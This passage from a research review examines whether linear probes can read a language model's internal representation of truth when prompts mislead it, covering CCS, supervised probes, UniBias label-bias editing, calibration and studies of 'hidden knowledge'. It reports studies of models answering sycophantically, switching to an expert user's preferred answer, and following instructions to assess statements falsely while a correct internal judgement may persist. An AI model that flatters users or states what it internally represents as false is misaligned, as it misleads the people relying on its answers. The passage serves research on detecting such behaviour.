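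Probes from the middle layers transferred best. Early layers carried little signal of any kind, and probes from late layers sometimes followed Bob's answers instead of the truth. The researchers therefore used the earliest layer where each probe's above-chance performance on Alice's prompts reached 95% of its maximum.

In these models, however, the late override changed the answer without erasing the information about which answer was correct. A new probe, fitted with truth labels on Bob's prompts, reached an AUROC of 0.862 on hard questions at the final layer, compared with 0.867 for Alice's. A probe fitted on Alice's prompts could no longer reliably detect this information in Bob's.

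Ordinary prompt biases appear in models that weren't trained to make those particular errors. Here, fine-tuning trained the error into the weights and tied it to a name that carries no information about the question. The same training also rewarded correct answers on Alice's prompts, which would tend to preserve the computation behind them. In the five arithmetic tasks, Bob's rule depends on the correct result, so the model probably has to work out the right answer before it can give his wrong one. That dependence can't fully explain the probes' success, because the best probe also recovered 98% of the gap in the task where Bob only looks for negative words.

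False examples and an expert's opinion, by contrast, seem relevant to the question and could change how the model works out its answer. The quirky models show that a model can give a wrong answer while holding a correct internal judgement, but they are weak evidence that this usually happens under misleading prompts.

### Other features that satisfy the loss

The results for CCS depend on the prompts used to fit it. When Mallen and colleagues included Bob's prompts in the fitting, the share of the gap that CCS recovered on hard questions fell from 54% to 15%. If truth were the only feature that fits CCS's loss, the extra data should have helped, since CCS uses no labels.

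Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss does not favour truth over other binary properties. Let h(q) be any property of a question that is either 1 or 0, such as whether the text contains the word "banana", and suppose a probe has p(x+) = h(q) and p(x−) = 1 − h(q). If h(q) is 1, the loss is [1 − (1 − 0)]² + min(1, 0)² = 0. If h(q) is 0, it is [0 − (1 − 1)]² + min(0, 1)² = 0. The probe therefore has a perfect loss for any such property, and its answers match that property exactly. A second theorem, which uses a slightly corrected form of the loss, shows that for any probe and any pattern of answers, there is a probe that gives those answers and has the same loss as the original.

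The theorems don't establish that a linear probe can express all these patterns, or that fitting would find them. To test this in practice, the team gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Without the extra words, CCS and two simpler unsupervised methods classified the sentiment of the reviews accurately. With the words added, their accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance. Many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, separated "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy. Supervised logistic regression still classified sentiment well, so the model's internal states still contained that information.

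A more realistic version of the experiment replaced the random words with an opinion, "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", again assigned at random. The unsupervised probes then predicted Alice's opinion and failed to predict the review's sentiment. They may have detected only whether two sentiment words in the prompt matched, which would give the same result as detecting an opinion. In T5-FLAN-XXL, an instruction-tuned model, the effect was clear only after the prompt had repeated the opinion several times.

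This suggests why CCS stayed accurate despite the absurd prefix. The prefix was identical for every question, so it could not divide the questions into two groups, and subtracting the average state would remove much of its effect. A user's opinion and the labels in a set of false demonstrations vary from question to question, so an unsupervised probe may pick up the misleading signal instead of the truth.

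Accuracy also changes with the prompt's wording, even without an inserted distracting feature. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the unsupervised methods did poorly on Chinchilla with a plain prompt. They improved when the prompt also asked for a literal reading free of popular myths. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method that detected knowledge would not need such an instruction. But the instruction could also have changed what the model computed, in which case the method would have detected a real difference. Differences between wordings were less systematic in the other two models.

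In a cleaner comparison using Mistral 7B, Mallen and colleagues drew the wording of each question at random from at least ten templates. With this change, CCS went from recovering 67% of the gap to none of it, while logistic regression on pairs dropped only from 87% to 83%. The truth was still easy to find with labels, so CCS failed because of its unsupervised search.

One possible reply to the objection comes from *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), which proposes grouping the pairs by their most prominent features and normalising each group separately before fitting the probe. In the banana example, this would put the two words into separate groups, so the difference between them would no longer stand out. The method should help less with a feature that behaves like knowledge, such as the model's representation of what somebody else believes.

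Farquhar and colleagues doubt another reply, that a model contains so few features that behave like truth that researchers could list them and pick out the right one. They reason that predicting internet text requires keeping track of what many different people and groups believe. Extra consistency tests would face the same difficulty, because a simulated person's beliefs can be consistent too.

Training the probe on labeled examples is the most practical way to avoid the problem the theorems describe, at least for questions with known answers. However, a supervised probe can still fail on kinds of prompts missing from its training data.

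### Supervised probes and misleading context

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, tested whether false demonstrations affect such a probe. They trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B's internal representations of plain factual statements, then applied them to 2,850 exam questions, each paired with its correct answer and with a wrong one. Some prompts began with five correct examples, and others with two correct examples followed by three incorrect ones. The probes separated right from wrong answers almost equally well in both cases.

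This is better evidence of a stable truth signal than the CCS result, because the probes were fitted without the false examples. But Bao and colleagues do not report whether those examples changed the model's own answers, so the examples may have barely misled the model. The probes also classified answers already written in the prompt, which may be easier than identifying the right answer before the model has chosen one. Probe quality also varies by model. In Llama-2-7B, probes fitted to affirmative statements failed on the negated versions for all six topics, while in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct they succeeded on all six.

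Instructions to lie change the model's answers far more. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) told models to assess statements incorrectly, and the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on simple affirmative statements fell from 97% to 10%. Linear probes could still predict the model's "true" or "false" output from its middle layers. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the factual signal survives and that later layers reverse the answer. The test can't establish that, because they trained a separate probe for each type of prompt to predict the instructed output. A probe that detects a decision to say "false" could predict that output as well as one that detects the truth.

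False context may also affect the answer partly through a truth direction. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) tests Llama-3-8B on statements about which language a person speaks, preceded by false sentences. Its theory predicts that after false context, the direction separating true from false makes the correct answer less likely. As predicted, intervening on the model's states in this subspace tended to make the correct answer more likely.

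### The truthfulness spectrum

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct test of truth probes under social pressure. They fitted probes in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction and ethical judgements. A probe fitted to any one kind worked well on the other four.

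The researchers created misled answers by asking the model science and mathematics questions, first alone and then with a short biography of an expert user who favoured a particular answer. They paired each case in which the model switched to the user's answer with one in which it kept its original answer. The paired cases had the same question and biography and differed only in the user's preferred answer and the model's response. The label therefore records whether the model changed its original answer, which was not always correct.

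Probes fitted to the five kinds of statement performed close to chance on these cases, with an AUROC of about 0.55. They read the model's internal states at the tokens of its own response, so the result means a standard truth probe barely detects when that response follows the misleading prompt.

The same probes scored about 0.55 on statements that followed an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. The labels in this test count true statements as lies, because the user expects false ones. A probe that tracked literal truth would score near 0, and one that tracked the user's expectation would score near 1, so these probes tracked neither consistently.

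A single linear probe fitted to all the datasets together did well on each, including the sycophantic answers. Ying and colleagues conclude that a model has some truth directions that work across every domain, some that work in only one, and others in between, and that a probe fitted to a single domain picks up a mixture of them. They call this the *truthfulness spectrum hypothesis*. To test it, they extracted several directions that work across all domains and removed them from the states. They still found directions that were accurate in one domain and near chance in the others.

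On this account, information about the model's earlier answer is still linearly decodable when the model answers sycophantically, but a probe fails to find it without labelled examples of sycophancy. Among the four hypotheses, this rules out the absence of a usable signal and fits a representation shift better than an unchanged truth signal that late layers override. The evidence isn't decisive, because the joint probe may detect something specific to giving in, such as a change of answer under pressure, rather than whether the answer is true.

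Post-training appears to widen the separation. In the base versions of the 70B and 8B Llama models, probes trained on four kinds of statement (all except ethical judgements) reached an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic answers. In the chat versions, they reached 0.62 and 0.59. The researchers suggest this change could help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but the comparison shows only a correlation.

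The most general direction was also poor at correcting answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the team added truth directions to the states at layer 15 and measured the difference in log-probability between correct and incorrect answers to factual questions. Domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small, and the helpful directions mostly strengthened answers the model already favoured instead of turning wrong answers into right ones.

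## Can label bias be removed by editing attention heads and feed-forward components?

Zhou and colleagues' method, UniBias, tries to correct label bias by finding components that push towards one label whatever the input and switching them off, rather than by adding a direction to the model's states. If this works, the bias seems to come from inside the model, but how much we can learn from this about the model's judgement depends on what those components were contributing.

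### How UniBias chooses what to remove

In the weighted sum that a feed-forward layer adds to the residual stream,

FFN(x) = Σ mᵢ(x) · vᵢ,

UniBias examines each value vector vᵢ and its weight mᵢ separately. It multiplies the vector by the unembedding matrix and keeps only the entries for the label names. These entries, called its label logits, show how strongly the vector promotes each label. UniBias does the same with an attention head's output at the last token before the answer.

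They then run a sample of texts through the model and apply three criteria. The *relatedness* criterion requires the component's label logits to have a large sum, which indicates that the component is relevant to the labels. The *bias* criterion requires it to favour some labels over others. The *low variance* criterion requires its contribution to stay almost the same from text to text. For a value vector, the standard deviation of the weight mᵢ must be small relative to its mean. For a head, the measure is the sum of the standard deviations of its label logits divided by the sum of their means.

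The printed formula for the bias criterion can't be what the experiments used. For c labels with logits gⱼ and mean μ, it is

(1/c) Σ (gⱼ − μ),

which is always zero, because deviations from a mean cancel. Logits of 3 and 1 have a mean of 2 and deviations of +1 and −1. With a positive threshold, no component would ever count as biased. The conference version by Zhou and colleagues prints the same formula. Their description, which compares each label's average logit with the overall average, suggests a missing absolute value or square.

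The order of averaging and taking absolute values also matters. Suppose a head's logits for "positive" and "negative" are 10.5 and 9.5 on every favourable review, and 9.5 and 10.5 on every unfavourable one. Averaging over reviews first gives 10 for both labels, so the head is unbiased. Taking absolute deviations review by review gives 0.5, so the head looks biased even though it is perfectly informative. It would also pass the low-variance test, with a ratio of 1/20. The written description implies averaging first, which would leave the head in place.

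The researchers set the thresholds with a grid search on 20 labelled texts per class, keeping the combination that makes the average label logits most balanced. On one set of film reviews, 80 combinations for the feed-forward vectors produced only four different sets of vectors to remove. The labels are used only to represent the classes equally, and about 40 unlabelled texts per class work as well. The method then sets the chosen heads and weights to zero whenever the model runs.

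### Biased components in Llama-2 7B

To study the preference for certain label names, Zhou and colleagues added up the label logits of all value vectors that have a label among the ten tokens they promote most. This sum does not depend on the input. It is higher for "positive" than for "negative", higher by a wider margin for "good" than for "bad", and lower for "satisfied" than for "disappointed". When the model classified film reviews without examples, how often it chose each label followed the same pattern. The sum is a rough measure because it counts all these vectors equally, whereas the input determines how active each one is when the model runs.

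Newer models also prefer some labels before they are given any examples. Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, tested two ordinary language models and three diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens over several steps. All five had 8 or 9 billion parameters. With some pairs of label words, a model gave the same label to nearly every text. In 73% of these cases, it already leaned towards that label without any examples. The model preferred the word that is more common in ordinary text in only 7 of 14 cases, so word frequency alone doesn't explain the preference.

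Head 29 in layer 16 attends mostly to the last example, and it still did so when the researchers reversed the order of the prompt's two examples, one positive and one negative. Head 19 in the same layer split its attention almost evenly on average, but for individual reviews it tended to attend more to the example with the matching label. Choosing the label of whichever example received more of its attention would classify 35 of 40 reviews correctly. If the examples were mislabelled, head 19 would presumably promote the wrong label, as a false induction head does, so "unbiased" here means only that its output varies with the text.

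Researchers found two sources of the preference for option A on four-option science questions. Some feed-forward vectors promote the letter "A" itself, and an attention head promotes the first option, even when the options are reordered. Since A usually comes first, the two effects add up.

### Comparison with output calibration

*Contextual calibration* corrects label bias without editing the network. It replaces the text to be classified with a placeholder such as "N/A", records the probability p̂ of each label, and divides the model's label probabilities on real inputs by these values. With two labels, this moves the decision threshold for the margin from zero to log(p̂₁/p̂₂). A model that gives "positive" a probability of 0.8 on the placeholder would then answer "positive" only when the margin exceeds log 4, or about 1.39.

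*Domain-context calibration* uses random words from the task's own texts instead of placeholders. *Prototypical calibration* fits clusters to the model's output probabilities on real texts. Zhou and colleagues compared all three with UniBias on 12 datasets, using one worked example per class and five different sets of examples. The average accuracies were:

| Method | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B |
|---|---|---|
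| No correction | 67.1% | 72.5% |
| Contextual calibration | 68.5% | 73.1% |
| Domain-context calibration | 68.7% | 72.1% |
| Prototypical calibration | 66.8% | 72.6% |
| UniBias | 70.5% | 75.5% |

UniBias has the best or joint best result on eight of the 12 datasets with each model. It also makes accuracy less dependent on the choice of examples. With the 7B model, the standard deviation of accuracy across example sets fell from 6.0 to 0.6 points on one set of film reviews, and from 12.4 to 3.2 points on a task of sorting questions into six types.

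UniBias's advantage over calibration is smaller than it appears from the averages, because different calibration methods do well on different datasets. Taking the best of the three for each dataset gives 70.1% for the 7B model and 74.7% for the 13B model, both within a percentage point of UniBias. This comparison favours calibration, since nobody would know the best method in advance. UniBias also uses 20 task texts per class, while contextual calibration uses none.

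### When an internal edit acts as a constant

Suppose a component adds the same vector b to the final state for every text. Ignoring normalisation, removing it changes the margin from u · h to

u · (h − b) = m − u · b.

Since u · b does not depend on the text, the component only shifts the decision threshold by a constant, and subtracting that constant at the output would give the same answers as removing the component. The low-variance criterion selects components that come close to this case, and the grid search keeps the set whose removal best balances the average label logits. Calibration is meant to achieve much the same balance without editing the network.

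On the film reviews, removing only feed-forward vectors raised the 7B model's accuracy from 87.2% to 94.2%. Removing only attention heads also gave 94.2%, as did domain-context calibration, and removing both kinds of component gave 94.5%. If the vectors and the heads caused separate errors, removing both should have helped considerably more than removing either. Removing vectors, removing heads and calibrating would all reach the same accuracy if each mainly corrected the threshold.

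The results differed on the question-type task, where removing feed-forward vectors added only 0.1 points, removing heads added 7.8, and domain-context calibration added 4.2. The heads may have had an effect that no constant correction could undo, or the calibration method may have estimated the constants badly.

Calibration may estimate the constant poorly. Guo and Yuan compared calibration methods in 45 conditions in which a model gave at least 80% of texts the same label and had close to chance accuracy. Contextual calibration repaired 16. *Batch calibration*, which subtracts the average margin over the test texts, rebalanced the answers in all 45 and restored accuracy in 36. Subtracting the average makes rebalancing almost automatic, but accuracy can recover only if the margins still rank the texts well. In the other nine conditions, the centred margins carried no information about the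 text. If an internal edit beats contextual calibration, that is therefore only weak evidence that it does more than a well-chosen constant would.

Zhou and colleagues report accuracy, which can rise even if masking only moves the threshold. Comparing the AUROC of the margins before and after masking would be a better test.

In practice, masking is unlikely to be exactly equivalent to a constant, because every layer after a masked head receives a changed state and may respond differently to different texts. The researchers list eight heads that they often identified as biased, all in layers 16 to 25 of 32. Removing these eight on every task, without a new search, raised average accuracy on six datasets from 70.8% to 74.0%, compared with 74.8% for the full method.

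The usual alternative to zeroing a component's output is to replace it with its average. For a low-variance component, this would preserve the biased contribution that UniBias is meant to remove. Comparing the two interventions would still be useful, because if zeroing removes the bias and averaging does not, the constant part of the output was responsible.

### Bias that survives correction

A correction can raise accuracy and still leave much of the label bias in place. Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, measured accuracy and bias separately for ten models with 7 to 40 billion parameters on 279 classification and multiple-choice tasks. One of their bias measures is the standard deviation of accuracy across labels, divided by overall accuracy. In a balanced two-label task, a model that gets 95% of one class and 5% of the other right scores 0.9, while a model that gets 98%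 and 42% right scores 0.4.

With at most two worked examples, the base versions of Llama-2 scored around 0.9 on average. With eight examples, the average fell to about 0.4, and adding more hardly helped. Contextual calibration improved accuracy little or not at all and made the bias of instruction-tuned models considerably worse. Domain-context calibration helped when there were few examples, but mostly failed for instruction-tuned models with eight or more. Light fine-tuning on 16 labelled texts improved accuracy and made it more even across labels, but also made the average output probabilities more lopsided.

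Reif and Schwartz suspected that placeholders and random words are too unlike the inputs that instruction-tuned models normally receive. They instead removed each worked example from the prompt in turn, asked the model to classify its text, and used the resulting probabilities to estimate the bias. With 8 or 16 examples, this clearly outperformed the other two calibration methods, though considerable differences between labels remained.

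This remaining difference in accuracy between classes doesn't show that the bias lies deeper than the output. For a fixed prompt and two labels, raising the threshold lowers accuracy on one class and raises it on the other, so some threshold makes the two accuracies nearly equal. At least 197 of the 279 tasks have two labels, and in those a large difference means the method's threshold was wrong.

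### Newer models and other edits

UniBias itself has a mixed record on newer models. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, tested it on seven benchmarks, presenting the options in every possible order. Three benchmarks used multiple-choice questions, and in the other four the model judged which of two responses was better. They also tested two output corrections. PriDe removes a model's general preference for certain option letters, and CalibraEval adjusts the output probabilities so that swapping two responses does not change which one wins. Accuracy averaged over the seven benchmarks was:

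| Model | No correction | UniBias | PriDe | CalibraEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 52.9% | 62.9% | 61.6% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.7% | 65.3% | 68.7% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.7% | 75.4% | 75.9% | 74.7% |

UniBias made Qwen3-8B's judgements depend more on the order of the responses. On RewardBench, a judging benchmark, the model preferred the same response in both orders for 45.9% of pairs, down from 73.8%, and accuracy dropped by almost 13 points. PriDe raised both consistency and accuracy. Masking heads can apparently remove abilities that the model needs to compare answers. The comparison comes from a paper proposing a rival method, which trains the model to give consistent answers, so the UniBias settings may not have been optimal.

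Another kind of edit removes a direction from the model's internal states and leaves the components in place. *SteerFair*, the method in *Discovering Bias in Latent Space*, finds such directions without labelled data, using constructed demonstrations of simple rules, such as the first option always being correct. *One Bias After Another* (2026) edits reward models, which score responses to train other models, by removing directions associated with the position of the chosen answer. In a model based on DeBERTa, an older architecture, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points on arithmetic questions. In two larger models, it went from 7.6 to 7.7 in the one based on Llama and from 7.8 to 6.4 in the one based on Qwen. In these larger models, either the positional preference does not lie along the removed directions, or later computation restores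 it.

An edit can also remove order effects but make the answers inaccurate. *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) describes an attention mask that prevents the options from attending to one another and gives them all the same starting position, so that shuffling them leaves the output almost unchanged. But with this mask, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on a question with 18 options was 4.2%, below the 5.6% expected from guessing, while the comparison method reached 63.3%.

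UniBias would probably miss heads whose misleading signal differs between questions. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied four cues towards a wrong option: a user's suggestion, a fake earlier answer by the model, an irrelevant fact about the option, and a worked example giving the same question a wrong label. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they replaced the outputs of eight heads with those from a prompt without the cue. This restored the correct answer in 69% to 92% of the cases where a cue had changed it, compared with at most 8% for random heads. These heads push towards whichever option the cue names, so their output varies too much to meet a low-variance criterion, and a fixed correction for each option could not cancel it.

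Their repair requires a clean copy of each prompt. A simpler edit reduces the model's attention to the cue, but it makes the model less responsive to correct cues as well as incorrect ones. In Gemma-2-2b, cutting that attention to a tenth removed 75% of the extra wrong answers caused by the user's incorrect suggestions and 76% of the accuracy gained from correct ones.

### Checking the truth representation

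If masking improves accuracy, the bias may never have affected the model's representation of truth, the edit may have repaired that representation, or the edit may have slightly damaged it while correcting the decision threshold. A truth probe trained on the unedited model and then frozen could distinguish these cases if applied to the same biased prompts with and without masking. The probe must be applied to states after the masked components, because earlier states are identical in both runs. For head 29 of layer 16, these are the states from the end of layer 16 onward.

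If the edit changes the answers but not the probe's scores, the masked components probably affected the answers without altering how the model encoded truth. If the scores return to their neutral values, that would suggest that the bias had reached the truth representation and the edit undid the change. If all scores move by a similar amount and their AUROC is unchanged, the removed vector may simply overlap with the probe's direction. If AUROC falls and stays low even after fitting a new probe on the edited model, masking destroyed information about truth or at least made it harder to decode linearly. Masking random components of similar size would show how much of any change comes from disturbing the network in general.

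## How much of the correct answer already reaches the output logits?

A model's answer preserves only the sign of the logit margin, so a probe could outperform the answers even if the information it uses also reaches the output logits. Villuri and colleagues tested this by comparing a model's answers, its margins and a probe on the same questions.

Qwen3-0.6B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, answered 1,200 logic checks. Each contained some premises and a candidate conclusion, and the model had to answer YES if the conclusion followed and NO if it did not. Half the conclusions were valid. The rest differed from a valid one by a single edit, usually an added or deleted negation. The model answered YES every time, so it scored exactly 50%. It also answered YES to another 503 invalid conclusions generated by fixed rules.

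The problems came from 30 logical structures, each written out for 20 subject areas. The researchers trained a linear probe on 29 structures at a time and tested it on the one left out. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.964. The model's margin, logit(YES) − logit(NO), reached 0.887 with no training. About five-sixths of the probe's advantage over chance was therefore already in the output logits.

The model still answered YES every time because every margin was above zero. Suppose a valid conclusion has a margin of 6 and an invalid one a margin of 4. A threshold of 0 gives both a YES, while a threshold of 5 classifies both correctly. The valid conclusion ranks higher regardless of the threshold. In Qwen3-0.6B, the average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, and the best threshold was a margin of about 2.9, which corresponds to a 95% probability of YES. A 97% probability of YES therefore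 suggested a valid conclusion, and a 93% probability an invalid one.

Psychologists separate these two aspects of a yes-no judgement with signal detection theory. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas, where H is the share of valid items that get a yes, FA is the share of invalid items that do, and z is the inverse of the normal distribution function:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA),  c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)].

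Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the judge distinguishes the two kinds of item, and the criterion, c, measures its bias towards one answer. Hit and false-alarm rates of 84% and 16% give a d′ of 2 and a c of 0. Rates of 98% and 50% give almost the same d′ but a c of about −1, and accuracy drops from 84% to 74%. If both rates are 100%, as in Qwen3-0.6B, both z-scores are infinite, and sensitivity can be estimated from the margins but not from the answers alone.

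The probe partly detects plausibility rather than logic, since a probe on states from prompts without the premises still reached 0.817. The premises mattered most when the invalid conclusion used the same words with the roles exchanged, where the probe scored 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them.

### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

Villuri and colleagues distinguish three possible results of comparing the margin with the probe, and predict what should repair each. If the margin ranks the questions well, the model is *miscalibrated*, and shifting every margin by one constant should repair the answers, as should any prompt that recentres the margins. If only the probe ranks the questions well, the verdict is *concealed*, and a correction needs access to the internal states. If neither does, the verdict is *absent*, at least as far as linear methods can detect. Qwen3-0.6B is mostly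 miscalibrated. The concealed part is small, with the probe outperforming the margin by 0.076.

This comparison can't detect a shift in representation, because the probe was trained and tested on the same kind of prompt and would find the verdict even if the encoding had changed.

### Moving the threshold

If the threshold is the main problem, changes in wording should affect accuracy mainly by moving the margins up or down together. The researchers tested five models from three families with three phrasings, two orders of the options and three pairs of meaningful answer words, for a total of 90 configurations. Accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero (rank correlation −0.93), and it was at chance beyond about two standard deviations.

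Some of that correlation is arithmetic, because when half the conclusions are valid and all the margins are on one side of zero, accuracy is 50% however well the margins rank valid conclusions above invalid ones. The stability of that ranking is more informative. Within each model, the margin's AUROC varied two to eight times less than accuracy did. In Qwen3-4B, correcting the threshold separately for each configuration reduced the standard deviation of accuracy from 10.7 to 2.2 points.

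A single constant, fitted on 29 structures and applied to the thirtieth, also raised the smallest model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. Placing the threshold at the median margin worked equally well without labels, but it requires knowing that half the conclusions are valid. Contextual calibration reached only 55.9%, and its estimates varied by two standard deviations between placeholder texts. The constant doesn't transfer well between wordings. With a threshold taken from another wording, accuracy was 77% to 83% if the two offsets were similar and 63% to 75% if they differed by two standard deviations.

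Four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect as the constant. They moved the average margin from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01 and raised accuracy to 81.9%, while the AUROC barely changed (0.880 to 0.893). These figures exclude the two structures that supplied the examples. The examples did reorder some questions, since the rank correlation between the margins with and without them was 0.79. In the experiments by Halawi and colleagues, by contrast, false demonstrations made the ranking worse.

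Letting the model reason at length before answering raised accuracy to 90.2%. A better threshold on the zero-shot margins could have raised it to only about 81%, so the extra steps probably added computation.

### What is left for the probe

| Model | Free-form accuracy | Forced-choice accuracy | Margin AUROC | Probe AUROC | Probe's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 | 0.076 |
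| Qwen3-4B | 93.2% | 92.3% | 0.979 | 0.989 | 0.010 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 94.3% | 0.980 | 0.989 | 0.008 |

The probe's advantage almost disappears in the larger models, though the probe can still be useful for individual questions. Of the 82 questions that Qwen3-4B answered incorrectly, the probe got about 52 (63%) right. But it got about 30 wrong that the model had answered correctly, so its overall accuracy was only 1.8 percentage points higher.

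The shrinking gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because the task is easy for the two larger models. A margin AUROC of 0.98 leaves a probe hardly any room to do better. It is unknown whether an 8B model would have a larger gap on problems that are hard for it.

In a second task, an ant moves around a grid, and the model has to say whether a proposed final position is correct. Every false position is the true end point of another path, so the position alone gives no clue, and a probe given only the position has an AUROC of exactly 0.500. For paths of four to six steps, Qwen3-0.6B had a margin AUROC of 0.538 and a probe AUROC of 0.581. Both are close to chance, so the correct answer is largely missing from the internal representations as well as the logits. For paths of two or three steps, the figures were 0.587 and 0.704. This gap of 0.118 is larger than in the logic task, and less than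 half of the probe's advantage over chance reached the margin. The finding that nearly everything reaches the logits therefore doesn't hold for every task, even within this one model.

### Where the threshold account stops

Adding a constant to the margin cannot correct a reversed ranking. When Villuri and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B for "B" if the conclusion followed and "A" if it didn't, the margin's AUROC fell to 0.03 with one order of the options, meaning that it separated valid from invalid conclusions almost perfectly but with the sign reversed. They attribute this to a failure to bind the verdict to an arbitrary symbol.

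Laubrock (2026) points out in *Represented but misread* that the threshold account cannot explain sensitivity (d′) below chance. Laubrock asked six open-weight models, before and after post-training (the stages that turn a base model into an assistant), whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Probes separated the two classes well, but the models' answers did not, and often ranked them in the wrong order. Post-training lowered d′ by 0.34 on average.

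Post-training had the opposite effect when the task was to judge whether statements, some of them negated, were true. Probes decoded truth almost perfectly in every model, but several base models did not use it in their answers until post-training fixed this. From the middle layers onward, the fix was located at the token positions after the statement. This suggests that post-training changed how the models used the encoded truth, although the encoding of the statement also contributed in earlier layers, strongly in one of the four models that Laubrock traced.

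Free-form answers can also fail for reasons unrelated to the margin. Qwen3-8B's accuracy was lower than the 4B model's because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO. Forcing a choice between the two words gave 94.3% accuracy and reading the margin with a fitted threshold gave 94.2%, so the threshold did not need correcting at this size.

The largest limitation for studying prompt-induced bias is that none of these prompts was misleading. The leaning towards YES came from the model and the format. The base version of Qwen3-0.6B already had it, with an average margin 2.6 standard deviations above zero, so preference training did not create it. A fixed prompt or the components that UniBias removes can easily produce a fixed offset, but a user who names a different option each time would not. The experiments also cover only synthetic English problems and models of at most 8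 billion parameters.

### Claims of a larger hidden gap

Several groups have reported that models represent much more than they express. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) had four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer questions from ten datasets in their own words, then trained linear probes to predict whether each answer was correct. The probes worked best at the tokens of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut.

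On trivia questions, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.85 in Mistral-7B-Instruct, compared with 0.75 for the best output-based score. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the gap was smaller, at 0.83 against 0.79. It was much wider in Mistral on Winobias, which tests how models resolve pronouns, at 0.92 against 0.59. However, the probes were trained on labelled examples from the same dataset, while the output scores used no training. On datasets they weren't trained on, the probes rarely did better than the strongest logit score. Most of what transferred between tasks was therefore also available at the output.

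They also sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. This improved accuracy on all three tasks they tried, by 30 to 40 points in some groups of questions where the model had no consistent preference for the right answer. The probe can't have done this just by detecting how hard a question was, because it was choosing between answers to the same question. But it was compared only with the model's default answer, a random choice and a majority vote, so we don't know whether choosing by the output scores would have worked as well.

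Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues made that comparison in *Inside-Out* (2025). They asked three models roughly 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they collected the model's default answer and 1,000 sampled answers, and added the correct answer if it was missing. They then paired each correct answer with each incorrect one and measured knowledge, K, as the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score.

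One question is which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. Two of the listed answers are correct, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four are wrong, which makes eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. If we score answers by how likely Gemma-2-9B is to write them, "Volvo" ranks above three of the wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none, so K, the share of pairs ranked correctly, is 3/8. If we instead ask the model whether each answer is true and use the probability of "True" as the score, K is 5/8. A probe on the model's internal states ranks all eight pairs correctly, but it gives "Volvo" a probability of only 0.08, so a probe can rank answers perfectly without its probabilities being sensible degrees of confidence.

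Across all models and question types, the probe had a higher K than the best of three output scores. The average relative gap was 40%, which would be the gap between a K of 0.7 and one of 0.5. It was 57% in Gemma-2-9B and 14% in Llama-3-8B.

A shared threshold offset can't produce this result, because adding a constant to the scores of all answers to a question leaves K unchanged. This makes it the best of the three pieces of evidence for a difference in ranking. Its weakness is the choice of output scores. By Gekhman and colleagues' definition, hidden knowledge requires an internal score that beats every possible external one, but they tested only three external scores, none of them trained. In contrast, they trained the probe on other questions about the same four relations. A classifier trained on the output scores and the text of the answer might close some of the gap.

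For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one although the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. But the probe reads the model's state after the answer has been added to the prompt. The model may represent the answer as correct only once it is in the prompt, in which case there was no earlier representation to override when the model gave a different answer. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers also improved accuracy only modestly, to 23.7% from 22.3% for choosing the most probable answer.

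*Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports that linear models trained on the hidden states of language models with up to 70 billion parameters often estimated statistics better than the language models' text output did. Because the comparison is with text, it doesn't show whether the better estimates had already reached the logits.

### Separate directions for knowledge and prediction

In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) trained two probes at each layer, one to predict the correct option and one to predict the option the model would choose. The weights of each probe span a small subspace of the residual stream. The average angle between the two subspaces was 60° to 80° in the middle layers. In later layers it approached 90°, about the angle expected between random subspaces.

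On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the knowledge probe beat the model's own answers by 21.3 points in Qwen2.5-7B and 19.6 in Llama-3.1-8B. The difference was close to zero on most tests of ordinary knowledge but large on some questions from BBQ, a test of social bias where about half the items call for the answer "undetermined". Llama chose that answer in only 13% to 27% of cases, and the probe in 38% to 51%. A general tendency to choose "undetermined" too rarely resembles a threshold offset, and the probe could have corrected for it just by learning how often that answer is right.

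The researchers then changed the model's state h as little as possible to a new state h′ so that

(prediction scores of h′) = (knowledge scores of h).

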